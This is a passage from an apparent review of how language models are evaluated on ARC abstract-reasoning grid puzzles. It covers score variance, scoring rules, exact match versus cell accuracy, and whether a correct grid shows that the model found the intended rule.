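|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 185 | 188 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 162 | 147 | 102 |
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | 76 | 89 | 57 |

GPT-5.4 passed 39 puzzles in the first run that it failed in the second, and 42 in the second that it failed in the first. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a model can or can't solve a particular puzzle. Results under ordinary ARC scoring probably change less between runs, because the stricter test fails the whole puzzle if there is a mistake in any of its five parts.

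*PotARCin* pools its two runs into 800 results and reports Wilson intervals, because two runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation. The margin on GPT-5.4's score of 46.6% is about 3.5 points either way. This is probably somewhat too narrow for a claim about new puzzles, since both runs used the same 400 puzzles. Counting only 400 results would give a margin of 4.9 points, and the right figure is likely in between.

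### Changing the score without changing the model

In Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests, LLaMA-65B solved 37 training puzzles instead of 18 when it had three attempts, each on a copy of the puzzle turned a different way, and GPT-4 solved 85 instead of 59. Nguyen and Trinh's figures show a similar effect on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 38.5% with its first attempt alone and 49.9% with two.

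Extra attempts help some models more than others. Suppose models A and B both score 40% with one attempt per puzzle. Model A always solves the same 40% of puzzles and never solves the rest, so a second attempt adds nothing. Model B has a 40% chance of solving each puzzle on any attempt, so with two independent attempts it solves 1 − 0.6², or 64%, on average. Allowing a second attempt can therefore reverse the order of two models, and there is no fixed formula for converting one-attempt scores to two-attempt scores.

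Evaluators also differ in how they score puzzles that have several test inputs. In Nguyen and Trinh's two-attempt run on the 120 public evaluation puzzles, the same answers give three different scores:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of test inputs solved | 84 of 172, or 48.8% |
| Average over puzzles, with partial credit | 49.9% |
| Share of puzzles with every test input solved | 52 of 120, or 43.3% |

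The gap between the last two rules is larger than many of the improvements that researchers report. Even the official rule can be unclear. According to its published description, the ARC-AGI-2 test averages scores over test inputs, but Nguyen and Trinh worked out that their semi-private scores were averages over puzzles. All 89 distinct scores they received were multiples of 100/720. Averaging over 120 puzzles with one, two or three test inputs each would give such multiples, because halves and thirds of a puzzle are both whole numbers of sixths.

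A reported score also rises if researchers choose the best result after seeing the test scores. Nishat and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on generated puzzles and tested its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, on the original ARC evaluation puzzles. Accuracy moved up and down between 0.25% and 3.5% during training. Their summary table gives the 3.5% peak, which they say they picked afterwards.

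Someone who trained the same model and had to choose a checkpoint without seeing the test results would probably get a lower score. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on separate puzzles and then running the test once. Nishat and colleagues also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the peak might move or shrink in another training run.

Choosing the best of several runs also inflates a score. With a standard deviation of 1.94 points, the best of five runs of the same configuration is on average about 2.3 points above their mean. Nguyen and Trinh's best configuration of the grid model averaged 33.06% over five runs, and its best run scored 34.86%. A rival system that scored 34% in a single run would fall below that best run but above the average, which is the fairer comparison.

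### What a report has to state

Two evaluators can get quite different results from the same model on the same puzzles. ARC Prize recorded Qwen3.8-27B as passing 40 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles, while Nguyen and Trinh's set-up solved 52 completely. Nguyen and Trinh had fixed the fault that made the model stop early, and they used their own token caps and reduced-precision weights. Because they did not rerun ARC Prize's procedure, they couldn't tell which change mattered.

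For a reader to compare two scores, each report needs to give:

- the puzzle set, the number of puzzles, and how the evaluator counted skipped puzzles and missing answers;
- the number of attempts per test input, and how the system chose which answers to submit;
- whether credit goes to each test input or each puzzle, and whether a partly solved puzzle earns anything;
- the number of runs and the score of each one, not only the best;
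- the exact model version, numerical precision, prompt, reasoning effort and output cap;
- how the researchers chose the checkpoint and settings, and whether they used the test puzzles to do so;
- which puzzles the model solved in each run.

A paired test requires results for each puzzle. If a leaderboard publishes only totals, readers have to use an unpaired test, which can miss a real difference of ten points on 120 puzzles.

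## What does exact match hide when a model gets the grid wrong?

Exact match gives zero to an answer with one wrong cell, an answer of the wrong size, a copy of the test input, and a reply that reached the output cap before any grid appeared. The score therefore doesn't show how close a model came. It can also rise or fall sharply after a small change in per-cell accuracy.

### From cells to grids

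If a model gets each cell right with probability *p*, independently of the other cells, it gets a whole grid of *n* cells right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Accuracy per cell | 3 by 3 grid | 10 by 10 grid | 20 by 20 grid | 30 by 30 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 37% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 67% | 41% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 91% |

On 20 by 20 grids, cutting errors from one cell in 100 to one in 1,000 raises the exact-match score from 2% to 67%. The median input in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set has 361 cells, and most outputs are the same size as their inputs. To solve half of the puzzles with outputs of that size, a model would need to get about 99.8% of cells right.

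In practice, the cells aren't independent. A model that picks the wrong rule gets many cells wrong together, and one that picks the right rule may get them all right. Suppose a model finds the rule for 60 out of 100 puzzles with 400-cell outputs and writes those grids perfectly. For the other 40, it uses a wrong rule that still gets 90% of the cells right. Its per-cell accuracy is 96%, for which the formula would predict less than one solved puzzle in ten million, but it solves 60% of them.

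There is evidence that successes cluster in this way, though for parts of a puzzle rather than cells. On the five-part test in *PotARCin*, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 passed all five parts of a puzzle 38.6% of the time, compared with the 20.1% expected if the five results were independent.

Cells also differ in difficulty. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this argument about text in general. They divide a text of *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context and are easy to get wrong, and the rest, which are nearly always right:

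P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

*e*<sub>key</sub> and *e*<sub>non</sub> are the error rates for the two kinds of token. They estimate that key tokens make up 5% to 10% of ordinary text, and they expect *k* to grow more slowly than *n*. On an ARC puzzle that moves one small object, a larger background would add many easy cells and few hard ones, so accuracy should fall with size much more slowly than in the table. This is a conjecture for grids, since their paper reviews earlier results on prose and has no new measurements.

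Large grids are still harder for models, and writing out more cells is probably not the only reason. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) reports a test of how well models judge distances on grids from 10 by 10 to 200 by 200. GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time on the five smallest grids and 8% of the time on the five largest, and mistakes about position became more common as the grids grew. A model that misreads where things are can fail on a large grid even if it makes no copying mistakes.

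### Steady progress that looks like a jump

Researchers have reported "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

Suppose each new model in a family makes half as many cell errors as the one before it on ARC-style grids with 10 by 10 outputs.

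| Model | Wrong cells per 100 | Grids exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0.02% |
| Second | 4 | 1.7% |
| Third | 2 | 13% |
| Fourth | 1 | 37% |
| Fifth | 0.5 | 61% |
| Sixth | 0.25 | 78% |

The error rate falls by the same factor from each model to the next. But on a test of 50 puzzles, the first two models would usually solve none or one, and the fourth would solve about 18. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the later models had gained a new ability.

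Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the choice of metric affects results on arithmetic, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When the whole answer had to be right, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero for the smaller models and rose sharply for the larger ones. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In the BIG-Bench collection, more than 92% of the claimed jumps in ability appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. Schaeffer and colleagues' formula treats tokens as independent, which they acknowledge is inaccurate, but it still reproduced the general shape of the reported curves.

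Errors can also build up over the steps of a problem. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), scores across 19 models stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose abruptly. The paper attributes this to mistakes accumulating across steps, partly because the last step in one set of questions was only simple division.

Later work has found jumps in performance that the choice of measure doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice exams and measured the probability they gave to the right option, which can change gradually. Even by this measure, performance improved only once the models' general error at predicting text fell below a threshold.

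In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random starting point split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The split remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on its worst token. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful group, so average performance rose gradually with size, even though a single series of models of increasing size could jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

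anokas proposed that ARC scores depend on a threshold in grid size. Most of the public puzzles are of a similar size, so a model that becomes able to handle grids that large suddenly has a chance of solving most of the test. He argued that o3's large improvement over earlier models might therefore overstate how much better it had become at reasoning.

The formula also gives a rough check on whether a rise in score is just an effect of the scoring. On ConceptARC-100, Qwen3-32B scored 10.5% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 63.5%. If errors in different cells were independent, that rise would require the error rate per cell to fall about fivefold, whatever the grid size, which would be a large improvement. Real errors are not independent, so the true factor could be quite different.

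### Why cell accuracy is a poor replacement

Giving partial credit for the share of correct cells rewards copying the input. Nguyen and Trinh compared the inputs and outputs of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and found that 69.8% of outputs in the public evaluation set have the same shape as their input. In the median pair of this kind, only 12.3% of the cells change, so a program that returned the test input unchanged would get about 88% of the cells right on that pair without solving any puzzles.

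Cell accuracy can make a weak model look good. The model in *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) got 89.37% of cells right on ARC-AGI-2 but solved 0.34% of the grids. The paper cites the cell figure as a sign that the model's training transferred successfully. But copying the input would score about as well on a typical puzzle whose output grid is the same size as its input, so the figure is weak evidence of any transfer. The model's cell accuracy was only 71.6% on its own synthetic validation puzzles, and the higher score on ARC-AGI-2 may just mean that those puzzles change fewer cells.

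Exact match gives no credit for copying the input, and random guesses almost never succeed. There are a billion ways to fill a 3 by 3 grid with ten colours, and 10<sup>900</sup> ways to fill the largest grid. By comparison, a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Guessing is more likely to succeed when the output is tiny. For a single cell, a guess has at least a one in ten chance of being right, and two different guesses double that chance.

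Exact match also needs no human judge, because a program can compare two grids. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee contrast ARC with Bongard problems, a set of puzzles from 1967 in which the solver must describe what distinguishes two groups of pictures. Deciding whether a description is correct can be subjective.

Cell accuracy is more useful for comparing versions of one model on the same puzzles, because copying would earn the same credit each time. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) uses it to study how Google's Gemma-4-26B solves puzzles when researchers interfere with parts of the network. The model normally solves about 23% of the grids, but any interference brings its exact-match score close to zero, so exact match can't show which parts matter more. Cell accuracy still gives zero to an answer of the wrong size.

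An evaluator could also rescale cell accuracy so that copying the input scores zero. If 50 of 400 cells change, copying gets 87.5% of the cells right. An answer with 380 correct cells, or 95%, would then score 60%, because it closes 60% of the gap between copying and a perfect grid.

### Size, colour and shape

Other measures check one property of the answer and can show where a model goes wrong. The simplest checks whether the grid is the right size. It distinguished between the smaller LLaMA models better than the number of puzzles they solved, which was small.

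Even the LLaMA model that did best on this measure got the output size right for only 54% of puzzles. About two-thirds of the pairs in the ARC-AGI-2 training set, which includes most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, have the same input and output dimensions. Always copying the input's dimensions, which requires no understanding of the puzzle, would therefore probably beat all four models, although some of their failures were puzzles too long to attempt.

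Output size is more informative when a low score could have several causes. Wu and colleagues recorded it for their puzzles with a single operation, 100 for each. These are the results for Llama-3-70B:

| Operation | Exactly right | Right size, wrong cells | Wrong size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 8 | 77 | 15 |
| Copy an object to a new place | 4 | 85 | 11 |
| Mirror the grid | 7 | 18 | 75 |
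| Scale the grid | 3 | 17 | 80 |

The model's exact-match scores for moving and mirroring were almost the same, but it failed in different ways. When it got a moving puzzle wrong, it usually wrote a grid of the right size and put something in the wrong place. When it got a mirroring puzzle wrong, where the output is larger than the input, it usually didn't produce a grid of the right size.

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) adds two object-level measures. Colour accuracy checks whether the answer has the right number of objects of each colour, and shape accuracy does the same for each shape. Both ignore position. In the falling puzzle from the first section, the upside-down flip would get full marks on both, because it keeps the 4 and the 6 and only puts the 6 in the wrong row. Copying the test input would too. High scores on these measures with a low exact-match score could mean either that the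 model moves objects to the wrong place or that it doesn't move them.

### Near misses and slips

Some wrong grids are nearly right. anokas noted several cases where o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or wrote a grid of the wrong size. Skipping a row near the top moves every later row up by one, so a cell-by-cell comparison could mark much of the grid wrong because of a single mistake.

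*ARCANA* is a set of 200 puzzles in the ARC format, based on real objects and events such as melting ice or rings threaded onto a column. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) checked every answer to these puzzles by hand and marked a wrong answer as a typo if it expressed the intended rule but had one or two wrong cells that usually didn't matter to the rule. They reported scores with and without credit for typos.

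| Solver | Exact match | Typos accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.3% | 51.2% | 2.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.2% | 43.1% | 13.9 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.7% | 24.9% | 6.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.4 points |
| People, on average | 58.4% | 69.0% | 10.6 points |

All four models are closed. They rank in the same order under both scoring methods, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini shrinks from 19 points to 8. Much of that lead seems to come from writing grids more accurately rather than finding more rules. The models had up to 12 attempts at each puzzle and people had one, so their gains aren't comparable in size.

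One of the researchers made all the judgements, with no second judge. This researcher counted doubtful cases as wrong, which should limit any inflation. But deciding that a wrong cell doesn't matter requires a view of what the rule is, and in some puzzles a single wrong cell means the model missed the rule.

Near misses seem to be less common on ARC itself, at least among people. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied a mechanical test to the answers from the earlier human study, counting a grid of at least ten cells as a near miss if one or two cells were wrong. Only 353 of 7,809 distinct wrong grids (4.5%) were near misses, and another 7.9% were exact or near copies of the test input. The two studies count different things, since a wrong grid that many people submitted counts only once here.

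They then looked for the rules behind the remaining wrong grids. They had a language model change a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle so that it would produce a particular wrong answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids. This worked for 49% of people's wrong answers and 51.5% of Qwen3.5-27B's.

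In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two demonstration pairs and fails on the third.

Rules like this, which fit some of the pairs but not all, accounted for 40.0% of Qwen3.5-27B's wrong answers that the programs could reproduce. The figure was 20.2% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, which solved far fewer puzzles. The stronger model was therefore closer to the right rule even when it failed, and exact match does not show this. But the programs are only possible explanations. For people's answers, the method typically found two different programs for the same wrong grid, and about half of all the wrong answers had no matching program.

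### When a reasonable answer is marked wrong

Some wrong grids come from a rule that fits every demonstration, such as flipping in the falling puzzle. LeGris and colleagues found that such rules explained 1.7% of the human errors that their programs could reproduce, compared with 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Shares this small would hardly change a model's score. Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles on average. If 6.7% of its errors came from rules that fit every pair, accepting those answers would raise its score to about 82%. The true share could be higher, because the method only looked for programs close to the correct one, and a very different rule might also fit. It could be lower, because some of the programs may be contrived rules that the model did not use.

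When several rules fit the demonstrations, puzzle writers usually choose the one people would find most natural. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) describes ARC as assuming that a simple rule that fits the demonstrations is better than a complicated one. Chen and colleagues likewise accept the rule that is most natural to people. In their clock puzzle, "rotate the pointer on the right dial" and "rotate the hour hand" might both fit the pairs, and they prefer the hour hand because it belongs to the idea of a clock. A model can therefore reason correctly from the pairs and still lose the point because it lacks human expectations.

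Another approach is to choose demonstration pairs that rule out the alternatives. Nguyen and Trinh used a program to do this for their synthetic puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if every competing rule gave a wrong output on at least two of its six pairs, which included the test pair. The competing rules were up to eight similar rules and every rule that differed from the right one in a single element. The falling puzzle would fail a check like this if flipping were among the competing rules. The check covers only the competing rules it includes, and Nguyen and Trinh didn't test whether people could infer the intended rule.

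The usual remedy is to allow more than one attempt, so a solver can submit an answer for each rule that fits the examples. This doesn't help a model that picks the same rule twice, and two attempts can't cover three rules, such as falling, flipping and moving everything down two rows.

A second attempt also gives the model another chance to avoid a slip or find a rule it missed. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by about 11 points. If ambiguous puzzles are as rare there as in the older set, most of that gain had nothing to do with ambiguity.

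## Does a correct grid show that the model found the rule?

A wrong rule can produce the right grid. Suppose the test input of the falling puzzle had coloured cells only in its top row. Dropping those cells to the bottom, flipping the grid or moving everything down two rows would give the same output, so a model that used any of these rules would be marked correct.

ARC's files contain the correct output grids but no written rules. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell whether a model learned the intended logic. Researchers have sought more evidence by asking models to state their rules, testing each rule on more inputs, and giving models other tasks that require the rule.

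### Asking for the rule

Beger and colleagues, whose paper first appeared under the title *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, collected rules from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC. All three are closed models. Team members read each rule and put it in one of three classes:

- an intended rule uses the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind;
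- an unintended rule fits the demonstration pairs but relies on something else;
- an incorrect rule does not fit the pairs.

The researchers took the human rules from an earlier ConceptARC study, which showed participants pictures and collected their written rules only for grids they got right. The models in the table below saw text, reasoned at medium effort and could run Python code. The last four columns show what kind of rule came with each group of grids.

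| Solver | Grid | Share of answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Right | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| o3 | Wrong | 24.4% | 9.4% | 52.1% | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Right | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong | 39.6% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 65.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Right | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
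| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong | 45.0% | 29.6% | 20.8% | 36.1% | 13.4% |
| People | Right | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

More than a quarter of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 7% for people. The size of this gap is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used an unintended or incorrect rule in all of those cases, their figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

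o3 gave the intended rule with only 9% of its wrong grids, and Gemini with 6%, so these models seldom found the right rule and then got the grid wrong. Claude did so more often, though some of its grids were wrong only in their format. Accepting other formats raises its score from 55.0% to 59.2%.

About half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fits all the pairs. These cases make up roughly 13% of all its answers, so o3 would have scored about 88% if every grid that followed from a fitting rule had counted as correct. LeGris and colleagues found a much smaller effect with their programs. Rules that fit every pair explained 6.7% of the Qwen3.5-27B errors that the programs could reproduce. The models and puzzles differ, and the programs covered only small changes to the correct rule.

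Whether or not their grids were correct, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule for about 57% of inputs, and Gemini for 46%. o3's 20-point lead over Claude in grid accuracy therefore came almost entirely from correct grids for which o3 stated a different rule, and from inputs where Claude stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong. Similarly, in a smaller test without Python code, o3 got 74% of grids right and Claude 61% over three runs on 48 inputs, but they stated the intended rule 60% and 59% of the time.

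When models see the puzzles as pictures instead of text, exact match understates rather than overstates how often they find the intended rule. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% of inputs but produced the right grid for only 5.8%, while o3 stated it for 40.0% and produced the right grid for 29.2%.

### What an unintended rule looks like

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the output is a single cell with the colour found in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to list the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. This fits the demonstrations and happens to give the right answer on the test input. In another puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a line along the top and a line down the right side, and o3 chose between them using an irrelevant feature, which gives the right answer about half the time.

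Some unintended rules work much better than this. In one puzzle, the task is to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. Covered shapes tend to have cells missing, so the rule works on all the test inputs of that puzzle, but it would fail on a stack where the bottom shape was nearly complete.

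It can be hard to decide whether a rule is intended or unintended. Beger and colleagues list as unintended a Gemini rule that treats a cell as outside a shape if it touches background connected to the edge of the grid, though a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way. Four annotators independently classified 192 rules to measure how much the judgements depended on the judge, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. That agreement is good, but too imperfect for a difference of a few points between models to mean much.

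People may also have relied on fewer shortcuts because they saw colours, which have no numerical order to exploit. Nobody has tested people on the digits. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on the usual text format shows humanlike abstraction. That is a fair reply about the models' scores, but it doesn't settle whether people would do better than models under the same conditions. Different people also settle on the same wrong rules. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports one pattern puzzle on which 71 participants gave one of the common wrong answers and 54 gave the right one.

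### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid that came with it, whether or not the grid was correct. The rule matched the grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. If the models had written rules unconnected to their grids, many more of the rules would have failed to match.

A match still doesn't identify the rule the model used, because different rules can produce the same grid, as in the falling puzzle. The prompt also asked for the rule before the grid, so the model could follow its stated rule when writing the cells. The grid would then agree with that rule even if the model had reached its answer another way during its earlier reasoning.

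The stated rules also change from one attempt to the next. In the three runs on 48 inputs, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of inputs. A single stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt, and the percentages in the table are a better guide to what a model typically does.

An older study, *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found that open-weight models could give right answers without the right rule. It used short lists of numbers instead of grids. In one puzzle, [A, B, C] becomes [B+C, B+C, C]. Each model saw five examples, then had to either state the rule or transform a new list.

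| Model | Stated the rule correctly | Transformed a new list correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 1% | 26% |
| Llama3-8B | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |

A model can get the right answer without finding the rule by adapting a similar example. If it has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7], it might guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Li and colleagues found that models did better when the examples were close to the test case, as we would expect if they were adapting examples. To check for lucky guesses, they also changed one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the gap.

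In another of their tests, a model that answered directly stated 46% of the rules and transformed 76% of the new lists correctly. When it reasoned step by step, it stated 50% of the rules and transformed 57% of the lists correctly. Reasoning seems to have tied the answer more closely to an explicit rule, though fewer answers were correct. The gap between stating rules and transforming lists may therefore be smaller in today's reasoning models. A 30 by 30 grid also leaves less room for adapting an example than a list of three numbers does.

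*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) used text-based games with hidden rules to test whether players who state the rules better also play more efficiently. The rank correlation between stating the rules well and playing efficiently was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Ten inputs for one rule

More test inputs can expose a rule that worked by luck. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) argued that the share of puzzles on which a model gets every example right could be a better measure of rule induction than the share of individual examples it gets right.

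ConceptARC-100 has ten test inputs per puzzle. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten on 93.2% of puzzles but all ten on only 23.2%. The table compares these figures with three simple accounts of the model, each chosen to give the same average score.

| | At least one input right | Average over inputs | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, measured | 93.2% | 63.5% | 23.2% |
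| Finds the rule on 63.5% of puzzles and never slips | 63.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Has a 63.5% chance on every input, whatever the puzzle | Over 99.9% | 63.5% | 1.1% |
| Finds the rule on 71% of puzzles and slips on 10.6% of their inputs | 71% | 63.5% | 23.2% |

The last account explains why Qwen so rarely solved all ten inputs. A solver that has learned the rule but makes a mistake on one input in ten will get all ten right only about a third of the time. But this account also predicts that Qwen would fail all ten inputs on 29% of puzzles, and it did so on only 7%. Unless mistakes are far more common on some puzzles than on others, Qwen solved some inputs on many puzzles without having reliably learned the rule.

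A wrong rule can produce this pattern if it agrees with the right one on some inputs. In the falling puzzle, flipping the grid works whenever all the coloured cells are in the top row. There is evidence that such rules are common. LeGris and colleagues classified the Qwen3.5-27B errors that their programs could reproduce. In 64% of them, the program applied the right operation but used the wrong feature to decide how to apply it, for example by picking out the rightmost object instead of the least common one. This was also the most common type of error among people, at 45%. Off-by-one mistakes, which look more like slips, made up less than 5% of the human errors. These shares may understate slips because the researchers first removed answers that looked like procedural mistakes.

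The stated-rule study supports the same conclusion, since o3 and Gemini rarely combined the intended rule with a wrong grid. So does *MatheMagic* (2025), which tested models on arithmetic with altered rules. Applying a rule was easier for these models than finding it, since most models given only the rule did better than a model given only 512 examples.

A third possibility is that Qwen found the right rule in only some of its attempts. Mondorf and colleagues sent each of the ten inputs in a separate request, so Qwen had to infer the rule ten times from the same three pairs, and it may have found the right rule in six requests and a wrong one in four. The 23.2% therefore measures how reliably the model finds and applies a rule from a fresh start, which is harder than working out one rule and applying it ten times, as a person normally would. An evaluator could separate finding the rule from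 applying it by putting all ten inputs in one prompt, though the longer reply would be more likely to hit the length limit.

A low score could also mean that the puzzles are faulty. The researchers corrected the puzzles that failed a first review, and a second reviewer then checked all 1,600 and judged 1,596 valid. For 68.9% of puzzles, each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model. This supports the researchers' view that most of the puzzles are solvable, but the other 31.1% may be flawed or just too hard for all the models. Even if all of those were unsolvable, Qwen would have solved all ten inputs on only about a third of the remaining 68.9%.

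The pattern also appears beyond Qwen and generated puzzles. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a system that solved 77.9% of the test inputs in the original ConceptARC, with two attempts per input. Each puzzle has three test inputs, and the system solved all three on 95 of the 160 puzzles, one or two on 52, and none on 13.

More demonstration pairs can help a lot, at least for a small network that learns the puzzles from scratch. VARC, which Mondorf and colleagues trained on the test's own demonstration pairs, solved all ten inputs on 2% of puzzles with three pairs per puzzle. With 24 pairs, it solved all ten on 58.3%, more than any of the language models. Three pairs may be enough for a careful human reviewer to see the rule, but VARC learned many rules from them that worked on only some inputs.

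Testing on extra inputs can't reveal every unintended rule. Claude's bounding-box rule, for example, would have passed every test input of its puzzle, because it fails only on inputs the puzzle does not contain.

### Using the rule in other ways

*PotARCin* tests models on more than new inputs. It borrows an idea from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models can answer questions about a concept correctly and still fail related tasks that anyone who understood the concept could do.

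The benchmark covers the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, one program generates new pairs and another applies the rule, so software can check every answer. The table shows the five tests and the scores of two open-weight models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ARC test | Write the output grid for a new input, with one attempt | 63.4% | 72.9% |
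| Definition | Write a Python program that is right on the puzzle's own pairs and about 300 others | 64.5% | 56.6% |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes | 63.5% | 42.4% |
| Generation | Make a new pair that follows the rule | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Editing | Repair a corrupted pair | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Inversion | Find an input that would lead to a given output | 85.8% | 76.6% |
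| All five new tests | | 38.6% | 20.6% |

MiniMax wrote more correct grids, but Kimi did better on every new test and passed all five nearly twice as often. The intervals around these scores don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. MiniMax may have produced more of its correct grids without a rule it could reuse. Weaker coding doesn't seem to explain its lower score on the definition test, since programs that crashed or would not load account for about a quarter of both models' failures there. The largest gap was in classification, where MiniMax accepted 40% of the pairs in which the researchers had recoloured a patch of cells, compared with 26% for Kimi.

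Kimi's results also suggest that the ordinary test understated how well it understood the rules. It repaired corrupted pairs for 80% of puzzles but wrote the correct output grid for only 63%. But some of the new tests are easier. Models often exploited generation and inversion by submitting the simplest valid grids, and one correct example was enough to pass.

### Does joining five tests explain the drop?

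Across five models, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary grid accuracy. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that passed each test 90% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all five only 59% of the time. *PotARCin* therefore calculates the score each model would get if its five results were independent. The last two columns of the table give results on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

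| Model | Grid | All five | All five if independent | Grid, P-ARC | All five, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

Every model did better than it would if its successes were independent, so each model's successes cluster on certain puzzles. We would expect this if a model found the rule for some puzzles and not others, or if some puzzles are easier. The clustering doesn't answer the objection, because five imperfect tests in a row would produce most of the drop anyway.

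The team's second control compares giving five different tests with repeating one test five times. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tried each again ten times. Giving all five tests once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for giving a single test five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5 points. Without the generation test, the two figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. On puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed, most of the new failures therefore came from its unreliability from one attempt to the next, and using different tests added relatively little.

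The third control compares a model's program with its answers on other tests. The team kept only programs that were right on the puzzle's own pairs. These programs agreed with the model's other answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was correct and 21.1% when it was wrong. *PotARCin* treats this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But part of this gap is unavoidable, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer.

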